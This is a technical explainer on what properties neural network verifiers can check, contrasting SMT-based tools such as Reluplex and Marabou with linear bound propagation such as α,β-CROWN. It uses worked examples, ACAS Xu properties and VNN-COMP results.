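# What neural network verifiers can be asked to prove after the move from SMT solving to linear bound propagation

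## Verification queries and the two families of verifiers

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in a given set. Testing cannot rule out a failure, since even a small range of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose developers explored replacing a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that even this many runs could miss a faulty advisory between the simulated points.

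Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, fall into two broad families. One builds on SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula over a theory such as linear real arithmetic has a solution. Users can combine linear constraints with "and", "or" and "not" in any way. The other family uses linear bound propagation, which computes linear functions of the input that lie above and below each output over a whole region. These verifiers most naturally take a simpler query, made up of a box of inputs (an interval for each input variable) and a list of linear conditions on the outputs. The strongest current tools belong to the bound-propagation family, so it matters which properties their users can no longer state, which they can state only after rewriting the query or the network, and which they can state easily but never get an answer to.

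### Networks, properties and queries

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a nonlinear activation function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If h₀ is the input x, layer i computes zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and then hᵢ = max(0, zᵢ). The last layer usually has no activation function, and its values are the output f(x). Each entry of zᵢ together with its ReLU is called a neuron, which is active when the entry is positive and inactive when it is negative. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, f is a linear function of x plus a constant.

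A property is a claim of the form "for every input x in the set X, the network's output f(x) meets the safe condition". The outputs that break the condition make up the unsafe set. For example, each ACAS Xu network takes five measurements about two aircraft and scores five advisories, with the lowest score marking the best one. One property says that if the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1500. The unsafe set contains every output in which that score is above 1500.

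A verifier checks a property by trying to satisfy its negation, which means searching for an x in X for which f(x) lies in the unsafe set. Such an x is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, complain that the standard query format makes users negate the property by hand, which is easy to get wrong. A user who forgets to do so asks whether any input gives a safe output, and a "yes" doesn't show that every input does.

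### How "and" becomes "or"

Take a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It has two hidden neurons. Their values before the ReLU are s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂, and after it p = max(0, s) and q = max(0, t). The network gives class A the constant score a = 2.5, class B the score b = p + q, and class C the score c = p − q. The property is that class A wins everywhere on the box:

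a > b **and** a > c.

A counterexample only has to break one of the two inequalities, so the query is

b ≥ a **or** c ≥ a.

A robustness property claims that small changes to an input leave the predicted class unchanged. With 100 classes, the safe condition is a conjunction ("and") of 99 inequalities. The query negates that condition, so it is a disjunction ("or") of 99 inequalities. Likewise, an "or" in the safe condition becomes an "and" in the query.

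The result can be written in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "ands" of linear inequalities. Any Boolean combination of linear inequalities has such a form, though converting it can make it exponentially longer. A solution of any one disjunct is a solution of the whole, so a verifier can handle each disjunct separately. *DNNV* (2021), a framework for neural network verification, negates the property, puts the result into disjunctive normal form and creates one verification problem per disjunct. It includes a theorem that the original property holds exactly when the property in every one of these problems holds.

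### Verifiers built on SMT solvers

In outline, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver has a Boolean engine, which picks one side of each "or" to try, and a theory solver, which checks whether the linear constraints picked so far have a common solution. If they do not, the engine backtracks and tries a different choice.

The formula also encodes the network. Weights and biases become linear equations, and each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases, either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. The small classifier has one choice for p, one for q, and one between b ≥ a and c ≥ a. This gives at most eight combinations, each a set of linear constraints that the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, can decide. None of them has a solution, so the query is unsatisfiable and class A wins everywhere. For example, when both neurons are active, b = s + t = 2x₁, and b ≥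 a would require 2x₁ ≥ 2.5, but x₁ is at most 1.

The solver handles the "or" in a specification the same way it handles the "or" inside a ReLU, so Boolean structure in a property is easy to write down in this family. The resulting query can still be hard to solve. A network with n ReLUs allows up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, and Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks even when the conditions on inputs and outputs are simple conjunctions. Solvers such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou therefore try to avoid splitting on most neurons.

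### Verifiers built on linear bounds

A bound-propagation verifier starts from a quantity to minimise. To prove a > b everywhere in the box, it is enough to find a positive lower bound on a − b, which is an output row, meaning one linear combination of the outputs. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes "f(x) > 0 for all x in the region" as the canonical specification and treats a subtraction like this one as an extra output layer of the network.

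The verifier computes a lower bound on the output row using a linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with straight lines above and below it, valid over the range that input can take. Substituting these lines through the layers gives a linear function of the network's input that lies below the output row. The minimum of this function over the input box is at a corner and takes almost no computation to find.

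In the small classifier, s and t both range from −2 to 2, so p is at most (s + 2)/2 and q is at most (t + 2)/2. For the row a − c, the upper bound on p and q ≥ 0 give a lower bound of 0.5, which rules out class C. For a − b, the linear bounds give 0.5 − x₁, which drops to −0.5 at the edge of the box. This negative lower bound doesn't show whether b can exceed a. The true minimum is 0.5, but the relaxation misses it because it allows p and q to be large together, which no actual input can cause.

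Branch and bound tightens the bound by splitting the problem into cases and recomputing the bound for each. If s is negative, then p is exactly 0 and the bound on a − b rises to 0.5, which is enough. If s is at least 0, then p equals s, but the bound stays at −0.5, so the verifier also splits on t. The bound is then 0.5 in both halves, so the property holds. The proof takes two splits and three final cases, while class C needed no splits. On a real network the number of cases can become unmanageable, as it can in an SMT solver.

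Both families of verifiers use case splitting. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows that Reluplex and Planet, another SMT-based tool, are special cases of branch and bound, where splitting a ReLU is the branching and checking a relaxed linear problem is the bounding. The families differ more clearly in the queries they accept. SMT-based verifiers take a formula with arbitrary Boolean structure, while verifiers based on linear bound propagation take a linear function of the network's outputs to bound. Some tools do not fit neatly into either family, even by this measure. For example, NeuralSAT, a current verifier from George Mason University, keeps the architecture of an SMT solver and uses an abstraction of the network as its theory solver.

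The best evidence for which approach wins in practice comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verifiers on shared benchmarks and equal-cost hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools "seem to converge" on linear bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs) within a branch-and-bound framework. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the same finding in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN, which grew out of the work of Wang and colleagues, won both times. Its closest rival in 2026, vibecheck, also has a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver. The makers of vibecheck produced it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

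"Converge" is only loosely accurate, though, because the finding describes the top of the rankings better than the whole field. NeuralSAT came second in 2025, and PyRAT, third in both years, relies on zonotopes, a different way of representing sets of values.

### Sound, complete, incomplete

A verifier is sound if no counterexample exists whenever it reports a proof, and every counterexample it reports is real. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reports either a proof or a counterexample for the networks and properties it supports. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown".

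Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, as the −0.5 above illustrates. Branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks, because splitting every uncertain neuron leaves only linear pieces. However, the bounds must account for the constraints that the splits introduce, such as s ≥ 0. Otherwise the verifier can keep failing on a case that contains no inputs, a problem that Wang and colleagues address.

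The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much the branching search adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, looks for counterexamples, then tries plain bound propagation, and then tunes the slopes of the relaxing lines to tighten the bounds, but it never branches. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN, which uses the same bound-propagation library, proved 1,982. Some of that gap comes from SuperSimple running without a GPU, and some from the other refinements in α,β-CROWN.

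Soundness is harder to guarantee than the definition suggests. Solvers often treat networks as functions on real numbers, while deployed networks run in finite-precision arithmetic. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list this mismatch among the problems a specification standard has to deal with. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes several well-known verifiers only as "claimed to be" sound. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the network, estimates the range of the outputs and reports "unsat" if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer calls these "unsat" answers high-confidence but unsound.

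### Logic, format and algorithm

When a user cannot get a property proved, the obstacle may sit at any of three levels, and people often run them together.

The logic may be unable to express the property. Linear real arithmetic can express any Boolean combination of linear inequalities over any number of variables, but not sines or products of two variables.

A property that the logic can express may still not fit the tool's input format. Most tools read queries in VNN-LIB, a standard text format, and read the network from a separate file. Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output, as Roy and colleagues explain, and version 2.0 removes that restriction. A tool may not support everything in the standard, however. In 2026, the competing tools used the 1.0 version of a query whenever it contained a construct they did not support. The parser of one new entrant, Agate, could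 not yet read strict inequalities.

The algorithm may also accept a query but not settle it in useful time, even if it is complete. The robustness tasks behind one 2026 benchmark have simple specifications, each consisting of a box around an image and a list of linear conditions on the class scores. α,β-CROWN still timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each.

Linear arithmetic and VNN-LIB can express disjunctive properties, but these can still be difficult for the verification algorithm. In one ACAS Xu property, when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network must advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. A counterexample is an input where neither of these has the lowest score. Expanding that condition directly gives 4 × 4 = 16 disjuncts, but they reduce to three, one for each remaining advisory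 scoring below both permitted ones. "Strong left" may score below "clear of conflict" at some inputs and below "weak left" at others, because the property only forbids both at the same input. Bounding each score difference separately over the whole region can therefore fail to prove the property even when every bound is exact.

A relational property compares several runs of one network, or several networks. For example, databases use networks to estimate how many records a search will return, and these estimates should be monotone, meaning that f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. Linear arithmetic can already express this property if the network's constraints are written twice, with fresh variables for the second run. VNN-LIB 1.0 has no way to refer to that second run, so users had to merge two copies of the network into one file to state the property.

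Linear real arithmetic, the older logic, cannot exactly state properties that involve nonlinear functions such as sine and cosine. One VNN-COMP benchmark has such a property. Its networks predict operating points for a power grid, and the predictions must not violate the physical constraints on power flow, which contain sines and cosines, by more than a set tolerance. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions either, so the benchmark's designers built the calculation of the violations into the network itself. α,β-CROWN can handle the property in that form because it can compute linear bounds for trigonometric functions as well as for ReLUs.

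## What SMT-based verifiers accepted in practice

General-purpose SMT solvers, and the logic behind them, allow any Boolean combination of linear constraints. Planet, Reluplex and Marabou, the specialised tools that could handle networks of a useful size, were much more limited. Their basic query was a single list of constraints that all had to hold together, and users mostly had to handle an "or" themselves. Comparisons with linear bound propagation usually miss this difference and credit SMT-based verifiers as a whole with accepting any Boolean combination.

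### The logic and the general-purpose solvers

The logic is quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. Its atoms, or basic statements, compare a weighted sum of real variables with a constant, as in c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ d, where the weights and d are rational numbers. The comparison can also be ≥ or =, and common extensions add strict inequalities. A formula combines atoms with "and", "or" and "not". "Quantifier-free" means that the formula cannot contain "for every" or "there exists". The solver searches for one value per variable that makes the whole formula true.

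Ehlers (2019), in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, a set of lectures, gives a small example:

(x + y > 3) **and** (x ≤ 2) **and** (y ≤ 2) **and** (x < 2 **or** y < 2).

This has a solution over the real numbers, such as x = 2 and y = 1.5. It has none over the integers, because x + y > 3 forces both variables to be 2, which makes the "or" condition false.

General-purpose solvers such as Z3, Yices, CVC4 and MathSAT read formulas like this in SMT-LIB, a shared language that, as Roy and colleagues point out, lets other software work with any of these solvers. To verify a network, the user writes it out in the same language. Katz and colleagues encoded a ReLU with input x and output y as an if-then-else,

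`(assert (= y (ite (>= x 0) x 0)))`

which means that y equals x if x is at least 0, and otherwise equals 0. The specification is just more assertions about the same variables. For the small classifier, in which class A should beat classes B and C, the query needs only one extra line:

`(assert (or (>= b a) (>= c a)))`

SMT solvers support "or" directly. They also treat inputs, outputs and hidden neurons the same way, so a user can constrain any of them, or encode a second network alongside the first.

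When Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017, earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz's team tested general-purpose solvers on two of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. They ran eight queries with a limit of four hours per query, and each query checked only whether one output could reach a given constant. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

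These specifications contained no "or", so the difficulty came from the network, not from the Boolean structure of the property. Katz and colleagues attribute the solvers' trouble to the lack of direct support for ReLUs and the use of exact arithmetic. All eight queries had a solution, however, so the comparison measures how well the solvers find counterexamples, not how well they prove that none exists.

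*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) reports similar results for a much smaller network, which predicts whether two vehicles will collide. It has 40 linear nodes, a max-pooling layer, and 21 ReLUs. Z3 did so much worse than Yices on the 500 queries that Ehlers left it out of the comparison, and Yices was too slow for practical use. Adding linear constraints that approximate the whole network made Yices faster, but it was still slower than Ehlers's own tool.

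Solvers with the full Boolean language were practical only for networks of up to a few dozen neurons. The specialised tools Planet and Reluplex handled larger networks, partly by using floating-point instead of exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex's safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

### Planet

Ehlers's tool, Planet, combines a solver for Boolean formulas (a SAT solver) with a linear programming solver. The SAT solver chooses which ReLUs are active and which are inactive, and the linear programming solver checks whether any input is consistent with these choices. Planet also supports MaxPool nodes, which output their largest input and are common in image classifiers.

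Ehlers defines a query as a network and a set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. The verifier must find an input that satisfies every constraint or show that none exists, so a query cannot join constraints with "or". *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes Ehlers's verifier, Planet, as a tool for convex properties, because the points that satisfy a set of linear inequalities form a convex set.

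Ehlers says he made this restriction for simplicity and describes a way around it. The user can encode the desired Boolean combination in the network by adding an output that is non-negative exactly when the combination holds, then ask Planet whether that output can be non-negative. For the small classifier, a MaxPool node could compute this output as max(b − a, c − a).

Planet contains a SAT solver, but its specifications had no "or" because the solver's variables stand only for the states of neurons. Keeping the specification a plain conjunction also helps Planet tighten its bounds. Before the search starts, Planet adds the specification to its linear approximation of the network and uses the result to tighten the bounds on every neuron, often several times. This is only valid for constraints that every counterexample must meet, and in "b ≥ a or c ≥ a", neither inequality qualifies. If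 the user runs Planet twice, once with each inequality, both runs get the tighter bounds, but the second run cannot reuse what the first found about impossible combinations of neuron states.

*DNNV Demo* notes that Planet's input format, RLV, holds the network and the property in one file. Ehlers provided scripts that translate networks from Caffe, a deep learning framework, into RLV. Other tools then adopted the format. oval-group's *PLNN verification*, the code behind the comparison by Bunel and colleagues, uses the same RLV files as input for Planet, for a branch-and-bound solver and for a mixed-integer programming solver. In that comparison, at least, the SMT-based tool's query language was no richer than that of the other solvers.

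A conjunction can still express a lot, as Ehlers's experiments on handwritten digits show. In one query, he looked for an image that a 1,341-node network would score higher as a "2" than as any other digit, by a margin of at least δ. This requires nine inequalities to hold at once. Planet found an image for δ = 20 in under five minutes and one for δ = 30 in about half an hour. It timed out after four hours for δ = 35, and proved in under five minutes that no such image exists for δ = 50.

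Ehlers also tested whether noise could turn an image of a "3" into a "4". When each pixel away from the border could change by up to 8% of the brightness range, Planet proved in under two minutes that it could not. At 12%, Planet timed out after four hours. Ehlers then kept the border pixels fixed but replaced the limit on each pixel with a different one, under which the noise on neighbouring pixels could differ by at most 5%. This rules out sharp edges in the noise but lets many pixels change a great deal. Planet proved in about nine minutes that no such noise gives a "4". This second set of inputs is a polytope whose constraints link pixels to each other, so a list of intervals cannot describe it.

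Each of these queries covered only one wrong answer, though. To prove that noise never changes the "3" into any other digit, the user would have to rule out all nine alternatives, using either nine runs or an extended network.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues extended linear real arithmetic with one new kind of atom, ReLU(x, y), which is true when y = max(0, x). The core procedure takes a conjunction of linear atoms and ReLU atoms and stores the linear ones in a table. For each linear atom, it introduces a new variable equal to the atom's weighted sum and records its constant as a bound on that variable. Every variable in the table has a lower and an upper bound, either of which may be infinite. A solution must satisfy all the equations, bounds and ReLU atoms.

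The table for the small classifier contains the equations s = x₁ + x₂, t = x₁ − x₂, b = p + q and c = p − q, ReLU atoms that link s to p and t to q, and bounds of −1 and 1 on both inputs. Class A has the constant score 2.5, so a user can check whether class B ever reaches it by setting the lower bound of b to 2.5. If the user also sets the lower bound of c to 2.5 in the same table, the solver searches for an input where both B and C reach A's score. To check whether at least one of them does, the user needs a second table, or a program outside the table that tries each case.

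Katz and colleagues point out that Reluplex can serve as the theory solver beneath an SMT solver's Boolean engine, and the combination would in principle decide arbitrary formulas. Their implementation was a proof of concept with what they call a simple SMT core, which managed case splits. It had no language in which a user could write a formula.

The Reluplex implementation had no file format for properties. *DNNV* lists its property format as "hard-coded". The program read networks from files, but the ACAS Xu properties were part of its source code. A new type of property required new code to map it onto the verifier's internal structures. To run further experiments with Reluplex, Bunel and colleagues copied its repository and added code.

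People who could edit Reluplex's code checked properties with "or" in them. Of the ten ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues define, six become disjunctions when negated. They settled five of these, and the sixth timed out. One of the five, which also has an "or" in its input region, took about 50 hours and 548,496 case splits to prove. For another, Reluplex found a counterexample after about 11 hours. A user who had only the compiled program could not enter any new property, with or without an "or".

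Later work in the same line has kept the conjunctive form. *Conv-Reluplex*, a verification framework for convolutional networks published in November 2026, still describes encoding networks and their properties as conjunctions of linear formulas and ReLU constraints.

### Marabou

Marabou appeared in 2019 as a successor to Reluplex. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the first version re-implemented the Reluplex procedure from scratch, with its own linear programming engine and limited support for reasoning about the network as a whole. It also gave users a proper way to enter properties. According to Marabou's documentation, users can either list inequalities over input and output variables or use a Python interface.

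*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) describes the first route. The inputs are named x0, x1 and so on, the outputs are named y0, y1 and so on, and the query is a list of inequalities over these names. All the inequalities in a file must hold together, so each file is one conjunction.

Their example is a neural network that steers a car in a crosswind. It receives the current and the previous reading of a position sensor, each between −3.25 and 3.25, and outputs a change in velocity. To prove that the car stays on the road, they need the network to satisfy

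−1.25 < y0 + 2·x0 − x1 < 1.25

for all such readings. A counterexample breaks this either at the bottom or at the top, and that "or" does not fit into one file. The solution is two files that differ only in the last constraint. In this case a compiler wrote them, but a user working directly with Marabou's files would have to do the same by hand. Marabou proved both queries in about 20 seconds on a laptop, for a network with over 20,000 nodes.

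The last constraint in each file combines inputs with an output. Daggitt and colleagues say that verifiers based on interval arithmetic or abstract interpretation, which push whole sets of values through the network, could not handle such constraints. They chose Marabou partly for that reason.

Today's Marabou exposes more of its engine through the Python interface than through its simple text format for properties. A program can use the Python interface to set bounds on variables and to add linear equations and inequalities, as well as piecewise-linear constraints such as ReLUs, maximums and absolute values. It can also add a disjunction, which the text format doesn't offer. A disjunction is a list of alternatives, each made up of linear constraints, and the engine can split on these alternatives much as it splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases.

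By 2023 Marabou was also competing in VNN-COMP, and *Marabou 2.0* reports its results from that year. Entrants receive their queries in the VNN-LIB format, so an SMT-based verifier was now handling the same queries as the tools based on bound propagation.

### How much of the logic reached users

Daggitt and colleagues write that the verifiers available in 2022 supported only existential queries over conjunctions of equalities and inequalities. An existential query asks whether some input satisfies the constraints. Their compiler therefore handles an "or" as *DNNV* does, by producing one query for each alternative.

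This is good evidence about everyday use because it comes from people who had to make a verifier work with other software. But it doesn't hold for a solver such as Z3 once the user has written out the network as a formula, or for the disjunction constraints in today's Marabou.

The same paper describes a limitation of Marabou's query language. Query files had no names for the inputs and outputs of a second network, or of a second run of the same network. Daggitt and colleagues say the engine itself did not have this limitation, because internally it has no concept of a network, only variables and constraints between them. They proposed numbering the variables of successive networks consecutively, but this had not been implemented in Marabou when they wrote.

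Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, made a similar change to Marabou. They wanted to check properties in which a second network recognises something that is hard to define in logic, such as a stop sign. Standard Marabou did not accept queries involving several networks, so they extended its input language, added a record of which variable belongs to which network, and made counterexample reports cover inputs to several networks. None of this required substantial changes to Marabou's core. Their language also added Boolean structure, since it allows any quantifier-free formula as a condition on inputs or outputs.

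Specialised solvers, unlike general-purpose ones, do not allow a ReLU constraint to be negated, because they treat it as a fact about the network. This was not a problem for Xie and colleagues, because negating their property reverses only the condition on the networks' results and leaves the description of the networks unchanged.

Their experiments show that the engine could accept such queries, but they used only small networks. They ran 2,200 verification tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each, and almost all finished. The largest pair had three hidden layers of 35 neurons in each network, and for many tasks the researchers shrank the images to 16 × 16 pixels or less. Most of the answers were counterexamples. Only one of the three types of property produced proofs, and only on traffic signs. Katz and colleagues had earlier used Reluplex to compare two copies of one network and show that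 small input changes never have large effects anywhere. They also succeeded only on small networks, since a second copy doubles the number of ReLUs.

A wider survey of tools also suggests that formats limited what users could verify. *DNNV* examined 13 verifiers and 19 sets of benchmarks. Of the 223 combinations that could possibly work, 68 worked without help and 166 worked after automatic translation. With translation, Planet supported 16 benchmarks instead of 5. The verifiers' own algorithms stayed the same, but the translation rewrites networks as well as properties, so not all of this gain comes from the property languages.

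Like SMT-based tools, Neurify, a verifier that combines optimisation with search, had hard-coded properties. Its users had to write code and recompile it to add new linear constraints.

The claim that SMT-based verifiers took arbitrary Boolean combinations is therefore true of the logic and largely true of the engines. People who wrote formulas for Z3 or were willing to modify Reluplex had that freedom, but people with a trained network and a released verifier usually did not. To check a property containing an "or", they had to run the verifier several times, modify the network or, with Marabou, write a Python program. These users therefore lost much less Boolean freedom in the move to linear bound propagation than a comparison of the logics suggests.

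The SMT-based tools had a more practical advantage in the constraints that a single conjunction could contain. Planet's noise model linked input pixels to each other, and Marabou's query about the car linked inputs to an output. Engines of this type can also constrain hidden neurons. Planet's definition of a query and Marabou's documented inequalities cover only inputs and outputs, but in Reluplex's table a hidden neuron has bounds like any other variable. In the small classifier, setting the upper bound of s to 0 restricts the query to inputs for which the first neuron is inactive. Reluplex makes the same change when it splits on that neuron and explores the inactive case, so adding this constraint reduces its search.

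## How linear bound propagation reads a specification

A verifier based on linear bound propagation has no equivalent of Reluplex's table, in which any variable could have bounds. Each step of the verifier's computation has a simple formula if the input region is a box, but the basic version cannot use a constraint that links two inputs, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Newer methods can, but how much the constraint helps depends on where in the computation they apply it.

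### From output conditions to rows

The verifier writes each linear condition on the outputs as c·f(x) < d, where c is a row of coefficients, f(x) is the vector of outputs and d is a number. (In this section a, b and c are coefficients and constants, not the class scores of the earlier example.) For the ACAS Xu property that limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1500, c has a 1 in the position of that score and zeros elsewhere, and d is 1500. The verifier proves the condition for the whole region if it finds an upper bound on c·f(x) below d. Many tools compute lower bounds instead, which is the same calculation with the signs reversed.

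Several conditions, such as the 99 score differences in a robustness property for 100 classes, become the rows of a matrix. The verifier processes the rows as one batch but computes a separate bound for each.

Bounding a difference as one row gives a tighter bound than bounding two scores separately and subtracting. In the small classifier, class B has the score p + q and class C the score p − q. Bound propagation shows that B's score is at most 3 and C's is at least −2, so subtracting gives an upper bound of 5 on the difference. Written as a single row, the difference is 2q because the p terms cancel, and its upper bound is 4, which is exact. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that merging the subtraction into the last layer improves the bound. Their paper introduced CROWN, from which α,β-CROWN descends.

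### The backward pass

The last layer is linear, so c·f(x) is exactly a linear function of the last hidden layer's values. The verifier then has to get past the ReLUs. Only unstable neurons need a relaxation, meaning those whose input z has a range [ℓ, u] with both negative and positive values. For these, the verifier uses two straight lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α between 0 and 1.

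The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph over the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is a free parameter.

For an upper bound on the row, a neuron with a positive coefficient needs the upper line, and a neuron with a negative coefficient needs the lower one. After this replacement, the row is bounded by a linear function of the values just before the ReLUs. Those values are in turn linear functions of the previous layer, so the verifier substitutes the weights and biases and repeats the process until it reaches the input. The result is

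c·f(x) ≤ a·x + b for every x in the region.

The verifier needs ℓ and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. It can get them layer by layer, starting with the first, by treating each hidden neuron as an output and running the same backward pass from there. Zhang and colleagues give the total running time as O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons, compared with O(mn³) for the final layer alone. In 2018, their program handled a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

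*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) extended linear bound propagation from simple layered networks to any computation graph, meaning any function built from elementary operations without loops. The paper's library, auto_LiRPA, still computes the bounds in α,β-CROWN. The graph can include more than a network. A typical graph in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from the verifier's developers, combines a neural controller, a model of the machine it controls and a function for judging stability. Each operation needs its own linear relaxation, and auto_LiRPA includes relaxations for products, sines and many other operations.

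This also makes it easy to mix inputs and outputs in one condition. For example, the query about the car in a crosswind bounds y0 + 2·x0 − x1. Once the verifier has a linear upper bound on y0, it only has to add 2 to the coefficient of x0 in a and −1 to the coefficient of x1.

### The maximum over a box

In a box, each input xᵢ varies between its own limits ℓᵢ and uᵢ, whatever the other inputs do. To maximise a·x + b, the verifier therefore sets each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative:

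max (a·x + b) = b + Σᵢ max(aᵢℓᵢ, aᵢuᵢ).

If the box has centre x̂ and half-widths εᵢ, this equals a·x̂ + b + Σᵢ|aᵢ|εᵢ.

Take class C's score in the small classifier,

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2, so both are unstable. The first has a positive coefficient and is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2. The second has a negative coefficient and is at least α(x₁ − x₂). Together these give

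y ≤ (0.5 − α)x₁ + (0.5 + α)x₂ + 1,

and the maximum over the box is |0.5 − α| + |0.5 + α| + 1. This is 2 if α is 0 or 0.5, and 3 if α is 1. The true maximum is 2, at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

Zhang and colleagues also give such a formula for other regions, such as Euclidean balls, that contain all points within a fixed distance of a centre in any standard ℓₚ norm. Boxes have the further advantage that cutting one along an input gives two smaller boxes, so α,β-CROWN can split the input region instead of splitting on neurons. The coefficients in a help it choose where to cut. According to Li and colleagues, one common rule is to split the input with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − ℓᵢ), since that input moves the bound most.

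### Choosing α

CROWN used a fixed rule that set α to 1 if u was at least |ℓ| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. CROWN could certify robustness against perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could, an earlier method that gave both lines the same slope.

But the smallest area does not always give the best bound. In the example, the second ReLU's range is symmetric, so the rule sets α to 1 and produces the bound of 3. The best slope depends on the other terms in the row, but the rule sets each neuron's slope separately.

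The next step was to treat the slopes as adjustable parameters. *Fast and Complete* (2020), the paper behind α-CROWN, tightens the bounds with a fast gradient-based procedure and uses them inside branch and bound on GPUs. Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the verifier can stop tuning at any point and still have a sound bound. It can also choose different slopes for different rows.

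### Enforcing splits with β

After a split on a neuron, plain bound propagation still maximises over the entire box. Suppose the verifier splits the example on the second ReLU and looks at the half where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. There the second ReLU equals x₁ − x₂, so

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 − (x₁ − x₂) = −0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.

The maximum over the box is now 3, which is worse than the bound of 2 before the split. It occurs at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where x₁ − x₂ is −2, so this point is outside the half under consideration.

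β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In this half, β(x₁ − x₂) is never negative, so adding it to the right-hand side still gives an upper bound on y. With β = 1, the right-hand side becomes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, and its maximum over the box is 2, the true maximum for this half.

In a deeper network, when the backward pass reaches the layer with the split neuron, the verifier adds βz if the split requires z ≥ 0 and −βz if it requires z ≤ 0. Every split neuron has its own β, and the verifier tunes all of them together with the slopes by gradient steps. The bound is sound for any non-negative values of β.

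The verifier can also use multipliers to detect combinations of splits that no input satisfies. Suppose the splits require x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and −x₁ − 0.5 ≥ 0. The first two imply that x₁ is at least 0, which contradicts the third. If the multipliers are β, β and 2β, the added terms sum to −β. The upper bound then decreases without limit as β grows, so the verifier can discard the case.

Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers used linear programming solvers to enforce splits. Wang and colleagues report that their approach was up to three orders of magnitude faster than verifiers based on linear programming. Much of the speedup comes from the hardware. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a GPU can bound thousands of subproblems at once as batched matrix multiplications, without solving a linear program for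 each one.

### Adding a constraint on the inputs

Now suppose the user only cares about inputs in the box where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which form a triangle. The first ReLU is inactive throughout this triangle, so the true maximum of y is 0.

The crudest approach is to replace the triangle with the smallest box that contains it. This is the original box, because x₁ can still be 1 when x₂ is −1, and vice versa, so the bound stays at 2.

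A better approach is to use a multiplier in the last step, as β-CROWN does for splits. For a constraint g·x ≤ e, the quantity e − g·x is never negative in the permitted region, so the verifier can maximise

a·x + b + β(e − g·x)

over the box for any β ≥ 0. In the example with α = 0, the linear function is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. A multiplier of 0.5 subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which leaves a bound of 1.

The remaining error comes from the first ReLU. The verifier drew the ReLU's upper line for inputs between −2 and 2, although the constraint limits them to between −2 and 0. If the verifier also uses the constraint to tighten this range, the ReLU's output is exactly 0. With α = 0 for the second ReLU, the bound is then 0, the true value.

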